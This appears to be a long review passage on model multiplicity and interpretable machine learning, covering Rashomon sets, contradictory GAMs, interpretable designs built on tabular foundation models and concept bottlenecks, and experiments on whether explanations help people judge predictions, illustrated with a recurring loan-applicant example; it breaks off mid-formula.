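*Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that the most common way to sample is to train a model repeatedly from different random starting values and keep the versions that are accurate enough. Sampling can miss much of the disagreement between accurate models. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties to the COMPAS data, they found an ambiguity of only 10%, compared with 44% when they searched the set directly. We can therefore use a sample to prove that accurate models disagree, but not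 to prove that they agree.

For each person, their direct search looks for the most accurate linear model that gives that person the opposite prediction, then checks whether that model's error is within the margin. Our applicant's lender could use this method to look for the most accurate model that would approve her.

Fisher and colleagues search for the models that depend most and least on a given feature. They define a model's reliance on a feature as

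$$MR(f)=\frac{\text{loss of } f \text{ after shuffling the feature among people}}{\text{loss of } f \text{ on the original data}}.$$

Suppose half of the past borrowers defaulted and the debt rule refuses half of all borrowers. If the lender shuffled the debt ratios, the rule would do no better than a coin toss, so its error would rise from 20% to 50%. Its reliance on debt is therefore 0.50/0.20 = 2.5. The other two rules ignore debt, so their reliance on it is 1.

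Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance within the Rashomon set. In this example it runs from 1 to at least 2.5, so debt is useful, but a model can be accurate without it. If the range started at 2, every accurate model in the class would depend heavily on debt. Correlated features widen the range because one can replace another. Fisher and colleagues propose shuffling debt ratios among borrowers who match on every other feature, to measure only what debt adds to those features.

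They applied model class reliance to COMPAS, whose formula is secret, by studying models that predict COMPAS scores. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them are probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one accurate model in their class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does. They could compute the range of reliance for linear models and some flexible nonlinear ones, but left neural networks as an open problem.

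*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) describes TreeFARMS, a program guaranteed to find every small decision tree within the margin. In the earlier example, GOSDT discarded a partly grown tree whose total would be at least 0.25, because it already had one with 0.24. If 0.24 is the best possible total and the margin is 0.02, a search for the whole set must keep that partial tree, since its total might still end up below 0.26. Running GOSDT on many random samples of the data is a poor substitute, because it mostly finds the same trees again or trees outside the set.

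With the full list, a lender can calculate how much each tree relies on debt and see which trees don't use it. But reporting the percentage of trees that use a reason can be misleading. Two trees that differ by one trivial split count separately, so a reason may appear in most of the trees just because the trees that use it have many minor variants.

### Additive models that contradict each other

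*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of fitting GAMs on ten datasets. Four methods had average AUCs between 86.4% and 86.6%: EBMs, XGBoost limited to one split per tree, smooth curves called splines, and FLAM, which penalises jumps and so produces fairly flat curves.

The models' graphs could differ greatly. On COMPAS data about 6,172 defendants, the spline model showed a strong effect of race on predicted reoffending, while a greedy version of the EBM showed almost none. Their AUCs were 74.3% and 74.5%, a gap far smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The spline model also showed risk rising steeply with length of stay, but FLAM, with an AUC of 74.2%, showed no effect.

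The greedy EBM always adds its next tree to the most useful feature, so it can attribute race's effect to features that correlate with race. The ordinary EBM, which adds trees to each feature in turn, showed a larger effect of race. A flat curve for race is therefore weak evidence that the data contain no racial pattern. The greedy version was also less accurate for some small groups. On an income dataset, its loss was 5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other".

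Some of the contradictions have a clear explanation. In data on 24,508 intensive-care patients, the EBM's predicted risk dropped sharply at a value of 332 on a measure of how well the lungs supply oxygen to the blood. Doctors usually don't take this measurement in healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. Splines are too smooth to show such a drop. The EBM's predicted risk also dipped near blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors treat patients more aggressively above those thresholds.

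This seems to favour EBMs, but Chang and colleagues also tested the methods on outcomes generated from known curves. The tree-based methods found a jump at 225 even when the true blood-pressure curve was smooth. Chang and colleagues still recommend tree-based GAMs, based on six criteria, including accuracy, the ability to detect oddities in data and how well the curves match known ones. These are good reasons to prefer one method, but an individual jump could still come from the method rather than the data.

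### Is a faithful explanation arbitrary?

Suppose the lender picked the debt rule from the three by drawing lots. It can truthfully tell the applicant that it refused her because of her debt. But if it had drawn the second rule, the reason would have been her credit applications, and if it had drawn the third, it would have approved her. Her debt led to the refusal only because of a draw that had nothing to do with her. Madsen and colleagues argue similarly that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a language model describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set.

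This problem differs from disagreement between explanation methods, which can arise with a single model. Models that calculate differently ought to have different explanations, although *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* treats differences between two models' explanations of the same prediction as a reason to question faithfulness. Interpretable models also have this problem, since all three of the lender's rules are easy to read.

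The argument is strongest when the models disagree about the decision itself. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) shows that such disagreement sets a minimum on the chance of error. Suppose the lender's training procedure could have produced 100 equally well-supported models, of which 70 refuse the applicant and 30 approve her. Either 30 or 70 of the models are wrong about her, depending on which decision is correct, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. "Correct" here means the decision the lender would reach if it knew the true probability of repayment for people with her features, so the result doesn't show that she herself would repay.

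The minimum doesn't apply if the lender has good reason to think its chosen model is better. Freiesleben and colleagues also require the models to come from the same selection process, so that they all fit what the lender already knows about lending. A lender might therefore reject a rule that considers only credit applications, however well it did on old loans.

It also matters how much the models' estimates differ. If all 100 models put her probability of repayment between 0.48 and 0.52, their estimates are nearly the same, and she is close to the cut-off. If the estimates range from 0.2 to 0.8, the data provide very little information about whether she will repay.

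If every model refuses the applicant but for different reasons, only the stated reason depends on which model the lender happened to get. The lender can then defend refusing her much more easily than telling her that debt was the decisive problem.

### Explaining only the model in use

A lender might reply that it only has to explain the model it used. This is right if the applicant wants to reapply under the same rule, because she needs to know that the debt limit is 40%.

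But the advice works only as long as the lender keeps the model. If the lender retrains it next year and adopts the rule about credit applications, she may be rejected again even after paying off her debts. The lender could guard against this by testing its advice on other models from the set. For example, a debt ratio of 35% and no more than three recent applications would satisfy all three rules, provided she doesn't miss another payment.

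This reply doesn't address whether the lender should have refused her. To judge that, she would also need to know how many comparable models would have approved her, since their approval may be grounds for reversing the decision.

### Choosing for a reason, or asking a person

The lender could instead choose from the set on principle. It might reject the rule about applications because it doesn't want to penalize people for comparing offers. It could then explain why it didn't use that rule, but the other two rules would still disagree about our applicant.

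Real sets of models can be just as hard to narrow down. When Marx and colleagues looked for COMPAS models with the smallest difference in accuracy between African-Americans and other groups, they found 102 competing models within one percentage point of the best on that criterion. They support using such criteria when the criteria reflect real goals, but not to hide disagreement. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) proposes comparing accurate interpretable models on causal reasoning, fairness and privacy, which may conflict with one another. Madsen and colleagues build their constraints into training, which narrows the set before anyone chooses from it.

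Another option is to withhold the prediction when models disagree and let a person decide. On the COMPAS data with 44% ambiguity, a person would have to review nearly half the cases. In a related dataset on violent crime, the models gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people, so African-Americans would suffer most if reviews caused delays or reviewers were harsh. Marx and colleagues suggest that organisations consider giving people with conflicting predictions the favourable one, in which case African-Americans would benefit most.

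A lender that wants to refer uncertain cases also has to decide which source of disagreement to measure. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* notes that predictions can change with the training data as well as with the choice of model. It describes self-consistency, a measure of how stable a prediction is when the same procedure trains models on different samples of equal size. If 70% of those models refuse the applicant and 30% approve her, two models picked at random agree only 58% of the time.

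Referral also does nothing for an applicant whom every model refuses for a different reason, because the lender would never refer her case.

### Reasons that most models share

The lender could give only the reasons that most of the accurate models share. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, uses 10,000 artificial credit scores calculated from a known formula to illustrate why this might help. Li trained five accurate opaque models on them and measured each feature's importance with SHAP. Three of the models appear below.

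| | Credit inquiries | Length of history | Credit utilisation | Delinquencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True formula | 37.5 | 31.25 | 25 | 24 |
| Random forest | 35.8 | 29.6 | 24 | 22.4 |
| Support vector machine | 35.6 | 27.7 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| Convolutional network | 37.8 | 35.4 | 22.6 | 25.4 |

All five models rank inquiries first and history second, and they differ only in how they order two features that are almost equally important. The shared part of the explanation is correct here, although Li takes the differences as evidence that no single explanation can be trusted.

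Li's own system, RashomonLLM, uses language models to write many explanations and combine them. One language model receives past cases, with a fifth of the features hidden, and writes rules in ordinary English. A second uses those rules to make predictions, and a third uses the errors to revise the instructions for writing the rules. This process repeats until it stabilizes, and the system runs it many times, starting from differently worded instructions. The system then splits the explanations into individual claims and keeps the claims that appear in more than half of the explanations.

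The explanations helped with prediction. On data about bank customers, the system predicted whether a customer would leave with 92.1% accuracy, compared with 90.2% for the winner of a public competition. On a balanced sample of clicks from a live-streaming platform, its accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 76.1% for the best specialised models. Replacing its explanations with irrelevant text of the same length cut this accuracy to 71.1%, so the content of the explanations mattered. Using 50 explanations instead of one raised accuracy from 75.5% to 77.1%, and using 100 brought no further gain. On the artificial credit scores, the system's ranking of the features had a correlation of 0.97 with the true ranking, compared with 0.71 for SHAP on the opaque models.

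These results don't show that the explanations describe what any particular model computed. Li calls an explanation faithful if it is close to the true relationship between features and outcomes. A lender could use such explanations to study what predicts default, but if it used them to explain a refusal, it might cite our applicant's debt when the model's decision was based on her applications. Tests that compare explanations with a known answer have a similar weakness. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) points out that these tests give high scores to the same explanation for every model in the set.

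A majority vote can also discard important reasons. Suppose 45% of the explanations cite debt, another 45% cite credit applications, and the rest cite neither. Neither reason has a majority, although 90% cite one or the other. Li proves that the system can recover the whole set of good explanations, but assumes that the system's runs can end arbitrarily close to each of them. Li also expects the method to work poorly when a prediction depends on hundreds of weak features, because a short description can't capture them all.

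Shared reasons are more useful for checking the explanation of the model in use. If the applicant's debt led to her refusal under that model, and also weighs heavily against her in nearly every other accurate model, the lender has good evidence that this reason didn't depend on which model it picked.

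## Can a deep network be made to predict through measurable features?

A lender choosing between an EBM and a foundation model can also divide the work between the two kinds of model. A deep network can do what interpretable models do badly, such as finding useful combinations of features or recognising what is in an image. A weighted sum or a set of curves then turns the network's results into a prediction. The applicant can read this last step herself, but how much it helps her depends on how much of the decision the network has already determined.

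### Using the network only to choose the terms

The safest design uses the network during development and leaves it out of the finished model. An EBM needs a short list of feature pairs. This list usually comes from a quick test called FAST, which can pick the wrong pairs. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) use TabPFN to choose them instead. Their method, TabDistill, gives TabPFN the training data, then hides different combinations of features in each case and records how the prediction changes. From these changes, it identifies groups of two or three features that have an effect together that they don't have separately. The groups identified in the most cases become extra terms in an EBM.

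Jia and colleagues tested this on 79 small tables, adding one to eight groups. They ranked nine ways of choosing the groups, seven of which were versions of their own method. In classification, TabDistill ranked 3.05 on average, compared with 3.81 for FAST and 4.31 for RuleFit. Ranks don't measure how much the errors shrank, so it is hard to tell whether a lender would notice the improvement.

TabPFN does not score the applicant, so the EBM's contributions are still the whole calculation. But the selection of terms can change the reasons she is given. On one set of regression datasets, choosing the terms from 400 sampled cases instead of 500 changed a quarter of the eight groups, compared with two fifths for FAST.

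*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) mentions GAMformer, a foundation model that goes further. It reads a table and outputs the curves of a GAM. The lender can then score every applicant from those curves without running the network again.

### A separate linear rule for each applicant

TICL³ keeps the network in use. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, built it on TabICLv2, another tabular foundation model. The lender would use it as follows:

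1. TabICLv2 estimates the risk of default for every past borrower. The program splits the records into five parts and shows the network the outcomes in only four of them while it makes estimates for the fifth, so no borrower's own outcome affects the estimate.
2. The program fits one linear rule to these estimates. All applicants share this rule.
3. When someone applies, the network turns her record into an embedding. The program finds the 400 past borrowers with the most similar embeddings and gives the closest ones the most weight.
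4. It fits a second linear rule to the gaps between the network's estimates and the shared rule's for those 400 borrowers.
5. It adds the two rules together. The sum is a linear rule for this applicant alone, and this rule makes the prediction.

If $P_j$ is the shared weight on feature $j$, $D_j$ the local correction, $z_j$ the applicant's value and $\bar z_j$ the average value, her score is

$$\text{baseline}+\sum_j (P_j+D_j)(z_j-\bar z_j).$$

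With invented weights, measured as changes in the risk of default, our applicant's contributions might be:

| | Shared weight | Local correction | Difference from average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0.20 | +0.08 | +0.75 | +0.21 |
| Debt ratio, per point | 0.006 | +0.004 | +12 | +0.12 |
| Each recent application | 0.01 | +0.03 | +2 | +0.08 |
| Income, per $1,000 | −0.002 | 0 | +5 | −0.01 |

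The contributions add up to 0.40. With a baseline of 0.35, her score is 0.75. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that the contributions explain this score and not the final probability, because the program limits each outcome's score to between 0 and 1 and then rescales the scores to add up to 1. This matters little for a loan, because the scores for its two outcomes, default and repayment, already add up to 1, so the adjustment changes nothing unless a score falls outside the range.

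Eisenberg and colleagues ran 386 evaluations, each on a dataset from one of four benchmarks. TICL³ was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2, and it beat CatBoost in 266 of the evaluations. It also beat EBMs on every benchmark, by 0.8 to 3.8 points. But the models trained on at most 1,600 rows, so the ranking might be different for a lender with records of 100,000 loans.

### What exact contributions leave out

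The network still selects which 400 borrowers count as similar, and the contributions don't show how. Suppose the lender's table also includes postcode, and both linear rules give it a weight of zero. A second applicant matches ours in everything but postcode. The network selects neighbours for her who defaulted less often, so her baseline is 0.20 instead of 0.35. Her contributions are the same as our applicant's, but her score is 0.60 instead of 0.75. The difference is entirely due to postcode, even though both women would see a contribution of zero for it.

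Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions don't describe how a feature affected the choice of rows or the fitting of the weights, so a feature with a weight of zero can still affect the prediction.

Their experiments suggest that much of the accuracy comes from the choice of rows. On ten datasets, the shared rule alone was 76.1% accurate, and adding the local correction raised this to 89.9%. A version without the shared rule reached 90.2%, but for 32% of cases it gave every feature a weight of zero and predicted only from the average estimate for the case's neighbours. On these datasets, the shared rule therefore ensured that every case got a list of reasons, but it didn't make the predictions more accurate. A faster variant blends rules that the program fits in advance around typical cases. Its accuracy was within 0.3 points of the main version's on all four benchmarks,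 but its contributions were all zero for 43.8% of real cases.

The contributions also don't reliably show the applicant what to do. A weight of 0.010 on debt implies that cutting her ratio from 42% to 37% would lower her risk by 0.05. But a ratio of 37% might give her different neighbours, which would change the weights and the baseline. To find out how the prediction would change, the lender has to enter 37% and run the procedure again, as it would with any opaque model. Changing the postcode and rerunning the procedure would reveal the hidden effect.

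Eisenberg and colleagues also used artificial data to check whether the contributions identify the features that determine the outcome. They gave each method the number of features to identify. TICL³ had an average F1 score of 0.54, where 1 means identifying exactly the right features. LIME, explaining TabICLv2, averaged 0.71. They don't treat this as a direct contest, because TabICLv2 doesn't use LIME's weights to make its predictions. That distinction is fair, but the result shows that an explanation can describe a model's last step exactly and still identify the relevant features less accurately than a post-hoc explanation does.

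### A vote among past cases

KernelICL, the method that Miftachov and colleagues propose, explains a prediction by pointing to past cases. It replaces the final layers of TabICL, the predecessor of TabICLv2, with a weighted average:

$$\hat y=\sum_i w_i y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if past borrower $i$ defaulted and 0 otherwise, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. In one version, each weight is proportional to $e^{-\gamma\|h(x)-h(x_i)\|^2}$, where $h$ turns a record into an embedding and $\gamma$ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. TabPFN-3.5 also ends with a weighted vote, but KernelICL's is easier to interpret because KernelICL processes the applicant and the past borrowers in the same way, so two people with identical records always get the same embedding.

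This cost very little accuracy. On 55 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the distance-based version was right in 82.9% of cases and a single TabICL model in 83.1%. But a vote is useful as an explanation only if someone can look at the voters. Miftachov and colleagues count them with a measure called perplexity,

$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i w_i\log w_i\Bigr),$$

which equals 5 when five cases share the weight equally. In their tests it averaged 29% of the training rows. At that rate, a lender with 10,000 old loans would have to tell the applicant that she resembled about 2,900 borrowers. Limiting the vote to the five nearest cases makes it easy to inspect, but accuracy falls to 81.3%.

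Five neighbours can show what the model treats as similar. On a diabetes dataset, KernelICL's neighbours were closer to the patient in blood glucose and body mass index, but further away in skin thickness and insulin, than the neighbours an ordinary method found in the raw data. This is reassuring about the model as a whole, because doctors regard glucose and body mass index as the main risk factors. But the comparison doesn't show which features made these five people this patient's neighbours.

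The vote may also be partly circular. The network learns where to place people from the past borrowers' outcomes. It could place the applicant near people who defaulted because its earlier layers have already predicted that she probably will too. The vote would then repeat the network's prediction without giving a reason for it.

Prototype networks use a similar idea, mostly for images. During training, the network learns a small set of typical examples, often patches of training images. It compares a new image with each of them and adds up the similarities, with a weight for each class. A bird classifier could support its answer by showing that the bird's head resembles a stored patch with a red crown. A dozen patches are far easier to look at than 2,900 borrowers, but the network still determines what counts as similar. A viewer may assume that the colour matched when the network was responding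 to the shape of the beak. The viewer can test this by changing the colour and checking whether the similarity falls.

### Named concepts in the middle

A lender may have only bank statements, with no column for anything it wants to use as a reason. A concept bottleneck model handles this in two stages. A network reads the raw input and gives a score to each concept on a list that people have named in advance, such as "steady income" or "rent arrears". A second model, usually a weighted sum, predicts the outcome from those scores alone:

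$$x \rightarrow c \rightarrow y$$

The same design works for an X-ray or a heart trace if people have labelled enough examples with both the concepts and the outcome.

This comes close to giving a deep network measurable features. If the model's score indicates rent arrears but the applicant has receipts showing the rent was paid, the lender can correct the score and recalculate the prediction by hand. The correction makes sense only if the score represents rent arrears alone.

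A concept score often contains more information than its label indicates, a problem known as concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. An explanation may correctly state how much this variable affected the output, but the variable's label is incomplete. Leakage tends to arise when developers train both stages together, because training then favours concept scores that include anything that helps predict the outcome.

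Suppose two applicants have equally steady incomes according to their employers. The network scores the first 0.95 for steady income and the second 0.75, because the second applicant's statements show payments to a casino. If the concept has a weight of 4, the lower score reduces his log-odds of repayment by 0.8. The lender wrongly tells him that his income is unsteady and doesn't mention the casino payments.

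The lender can look for leakage by retraining the second stage on the correct concept labels. If the retrained stage predicts default with 78% accuracy, but the original reaches 84% using the network's scores, the scores must contain something that the labels don't. The lender can also check whether, among people whose incomes really are steady, the scores still predict default or gender. Neither test is conclusive, because a score of 0.75 may legitimately mean that someone's income is a little less steady, which a yes-or-no label can't express.

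Training the two stages separately removes the main incentive for leakage. The model's accuracy then depends on how good the list of concepts is. If gambling matters but isn't on the list, the model will probably be less accurate.

### One measure in place of most of a network

Mirai is a deep network that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years from her mammograms. According to Diagnostic Imaging, it uses a convolutional network to process the images and a transformer to combine the results. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) kept the convolutional network and replaced the rest with a measure of how much the left and right breasts differ.

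The convolutional network turns each image into a grid, with a list of numbers describing the tissue at each position. The program flips the right breast's grid so that it lines up with the left one, then subtracts one from the other. *VMRA-MaR* (2025), which builds on this approach, writes the size of the difference at row $h$ and column $w$ as

$$D(h,w)=\sqrt{\sum_c \bigl(L_c(h,w)-R^F_c(h,w)\bigr)^2},$$

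where $L$ is the left grid, $R^F$ the flipped right grid, and $c$ runs over the numbers in each list. If the lists at one position were (3, 1) and (0, 5), the difference would be $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. The program looks for the place where the difference is largest, and a radiologist can then examine the same place on both breasts.

The study used 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 patients, according to Health Tech World's *Researchers develop deep learning model to predict breast cancer*. Donnelly and colleagues report these AUCs:

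| | AsymMirai | Mirai |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer within one year | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Cancer within five years | 0.66 | 0.71 |

They conclude that the measure "approximated the predictive power of Mirai". A single kind of comparison gets impressively close, but a loss of 0.05 is considerable in this field. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes a separate study in which Mirai had a five-year AUC of 0.67 and Tyrer-Cuzick, a traditional clinical risk model, had 0.61. AsymMirai may therefore lose most of Mirai's advantage over the clinical model, although AUCs from different groups of patients aren't directly comparable, and a 2025 review, *Deep learning in breast cancer risk prediction*, lists 0.79 for Mirai.

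Donnelly and colleagues also conclude that asymmetry was "a key to Mirai's reasoning", but the evidence for this is weaker. The two models' one-year risk scores had a correlation of about 0.68, so AsymMirai's scores account for a little under half of the variation in Mirai's ($0.68^2 \approx 0.46$). Even close agreement wouldn't show that Mirai relies on asymmetry, because a surrogate can match a model's predictions while relying on a different feature. A more direct test would be to edit mammograms to remove the asymmetry and measure how much Mirai's scores change.

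Studying Mirai gave other researchers a feature they could use, asymmetry between the breasts, though *STA-Risk* (2025) notes that clinicians had already recognised it as a marker of risk. AsymMirai added a way to locate and measure this asymmetry automatically, and an estimate of how well it predicts cancer by itself. *VMRA-MaR* tracks the most asymmetric spot from one screening to the next, and gives it more weight if it stays in nearly the same place. *Mammo-FM* (2025) applies AsymMirai's design to a newer image network and trains the resulting model partly to imitate Mirai's five-year predictions.

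The asymmetry score is only partly a measurable feature. Anyone can check where the difference is, but its size depends on numbers inside the convolutional network that have no agreed meaning. Another hospital could reproduce the score only by running the same network. A difference in breast density, measured in standard units over a defined area, would fully meet the definition, but it might not predict cancer as accurately.

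### A language model with named concepts

Steerling-8B, the masked-word model that Madsen and colleagues described in August 2026, works somewhat like a concept bottleneck. It has eight billion adjustable numbers and a library of 33,732 labels, nearly all of them for topics. Just before the model chooses a word, it splits its internal state into three parts:

$$\bar h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon$$

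The first part, $\hat k$, is a weighted sum of named concepts. The second, $\hat u$, is a weighted sum of concepts that the model learned without names, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The last step of the model is linear, so the score for each possible word is exactly the sum of the contributions from these parts. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at each position in the text.

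On average, the concepts account for 87.6% of the size of these contributions, and the remainder for 12.4%. The 87.6% doesn't show how much of a prediction passes through ideas that a person would recognise, because it includes the unnamed concepts, and the library has three of those for every named one. Madsen and colleagues could have raised the figure to 100% by dropping the remainder, but they kept it because the model lost so much ability without it in a smaller trial.

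They also tested the names. They showed people only the words most typical of each concept and asked whether those words formed a recognisable idea. People said yes in 55% of responses and called the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a blind comparison of 34 concepts, the names written by a language model scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit, and names written by people scored 3.50. This is good evidence that the names suit the texts labelled with them, but it doesn't rule out leakage, because the number that Steerling-8B computes for a concept could also contain other information.

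During training, Madsen and colleagues tried to limit leakage by often replacing the model's concept scores with the correct ones. They gradually stopped doing this because the correct scores aren't available when people use the model. They also penalised overlap between the named and unnamed parts, but this can't stop a named concept from carrying information that its name doesn't describe.

On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In more controlled comparisons, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the concept parts, and found that the drop in performance from adding them didn't grow with scale.

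If a lender used such a model to assess applications, it could report exactly how much a concept like "household debt" had added to the score for the word "refuse". How the transformer assigned that concept to her file would remain as opaque as TICL³'s choice of neighbours. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that a person can understand the whole model.

### Looking inside TabPFN

Researchers can try to work out what an existing network computes instead of redesigning it. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, gave TabPFN v2 artificial tables in which the outcome was $a\cdot b+c$. They trained probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a chosen quantity from the network's internal numbers. Probes recovered the product $a\cdot b$ better from the middle layers than from the later ones, which suggests that the network multiplies first and adds afterwards.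 A probe could also recover the final answer at about the fifth layer, although the network's own output step didn't give the right answer until about the eighth.

The weights in a formula were harder to find. When the outcome was $\alpha x+\beta y$, with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in each table, a probe trained across the tables did badly. The network seems to represent the weights differently for every table. The probe worked after the researchers merged the tables into one and added a column indicating which weights applied, but they suspect it was identifying which weights went with which rows rather than decoding the weights themselves.

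A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, tested use directly in the newer TabPFN-2.5 by switching off attention heads, the components that move information between columns. The model has 18 layers with three heads each. For $a\cdot b+c$, switching off head 2 in the first layer had about five times as much effect as switching off either of the other heads in any layer. For an outcome that depended on 50 features, head 2 again had the largest effect, but in the seventeenth layer. These are two separate components, because each layer has its own heads, and the shared number may be a coincidence. The researchers say that two artificial datasets are too few to establish a general pattern.

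None of this comes close to explaining why TabPFN would refuse our applicant. Training a probe requires knowing the right answer in advance, and a lender doesn't know the true formula for default. Knowing which heads matter on average across hundreds of rows doesn't show how her debt affected her score. Both studies also examined older and smaller versions than TabPFN-3.5. If the network represents weights differently for each table, explaining its prediction from its internals would first require finding how it represents the effect of debt in this lender's records, and that work might have to be repeated whenever the records changed.

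## Do explanations help people judge predictions?

Suppose a loan officer reviews the model's refusals before the lender sends them out. For our applicant, he sees the prediction and a list of each feature's contribution to it. The lender hopes the list will help him notice when the model is wrong, for example because her debt ratio includes her brother's loan. A faithful explanation gives him a chance to notice, but he might misread it or find it so convincing that he stops checking. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to test them on people.

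### Levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation:

- Application-grounded evaluation uses the real task and the people who do it. A lender might have its officers review applications with and without explanations, and count the errors they catch.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses people, often without special training, on a simplified task. They might predict the model's output for a given case (forward simulation), or say which changes to the case would produce a different output (counterfactual simulation).
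- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. It measures a proxy, such as the depth of a decision tree.

Doshi-Velez and Kim think proxies are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question. Automatic faithfulness measures don't involve people either. Dembinsky and colleagues stress that an explanation can be correct without seeming plausible to people, or the reverse.

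Few papers on explainable AI report any test on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database for titles and abstracts about explainable or interpretable AI. They found 18,254 papers, of which 253 also contained a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". Three people scored each of these and set aside 16 as off topic. Of the other 237, 128 included a test of their method on people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

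The true share is probably higher. The search terms didn't include "user study" or "participants", so the search could have missed papers that described their experiments only in those words. Suh and colleagues also cite a review which found that a fifth of 300 papers from leading conferences had evaluated their methods with users. They acknowledge that their search was imprecise, but note that even ten times as many tests would raise the share to only 7%.

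Many of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and others relied on two or three experts. Some evaluations consisted only of a yes-or-no question about whether people found the method explainable.

### Agreement is not accuracy

When someone says an explanation helped them, that shows they liked it, but not that they understood the model. Researchers can test understanding by asking people to predict the model's output, and they usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Agreement is how often people's decisions match the model's predictions, and accuracy is how often their final decisions are right. An explanation can increase any one of these while leaving the others unchanged or reducing them.

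Appropriate reliance means following a prediction when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers have to count these two kinds of case separately. Following a wrong prediction is called over-reliance. Suppose the loan officer reviews 100 applications, and the model is right about 80 of them:

| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B | Perfect reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
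| Right predictions he follows (of 80) | 70 | 72 | 78 | 80 |
| Wrong predictions he follows (of 20) | 8 | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| Agreement with the model | 78 | 88 | 88 | 80 |
| Right decisions | 82 | 76 | 88 | 100 |

Both explanations raise his agreement with the model from 78 to 88. With explanation A, he makes fewer right decisions than before, and fewer than if he had always followed the model. With explanation B, he makes more right decisions, but only because he follows a mostly accurate model more often. He catches 10 of its errors, down from 12 without an explanation. The lender could have got the same improvement by telling him to override the model less often.

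In general, if the model is right with probability $p$, and he follows right predictions at rate $a$ and wrong ones at rate $b$, his accuracy on yes-or-no decisions is

$$p\,a+(1-p)(1-b).$$

If an explanation raises the rate at which a person follows the model by the same amount $d$ when the model is right and when it is wrong, the person's accuracy rises by $(2p-1)d$, where $p$ is the model's accuracy. With a model that is right 75% of the time, following it 10 percentage points more often adds 5 percentage points of accuracy, even if the person is no better at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones.

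Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found this kind of improvement in an experiment with 240 people. Participants judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system that used both photographs and specifications. Written explanations made their decisions more accurate, but mainly because they followed the advice more, not because they got better at spotting bad advice. Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the specifications. When these assessments agreed, people followed the combined advice more often, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether the assessments agreed or not. When the assessments conflicted, seeing them made no difference.

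This way of scoring reliance can be unfair to a loan officer. An applicant with a 21% chance of repaying might still repay, and the officer who refused her would then count as having followed a wrong prediction, although he could not have known from her file that it was wrong. Experiments reduce this unfairness by comparing groups that see the same cases.

### Does seeing the model help?

Showing people the model itself should help if they struggle only because post-hoc explanations can be unfaithful. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw its weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but everyone saw all eight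 features of each apartment. The researchers chose the ordinary apartments so that the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded prediction, so only the presentation differed.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. Transparency therefore improved understanding, provided the model was small. But these participants followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following the model more closely would have helped, because on ordinary apartments it was more accurate than the participants, whose adjustments made its predictions worse.

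The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a mistake. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so they greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the weights corrected this price less than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

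Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before seeing the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

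The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction. If $u_1$ is someone's first estimate, $u_2$ the final one and $m$ the model's prediction, the weight of advice is

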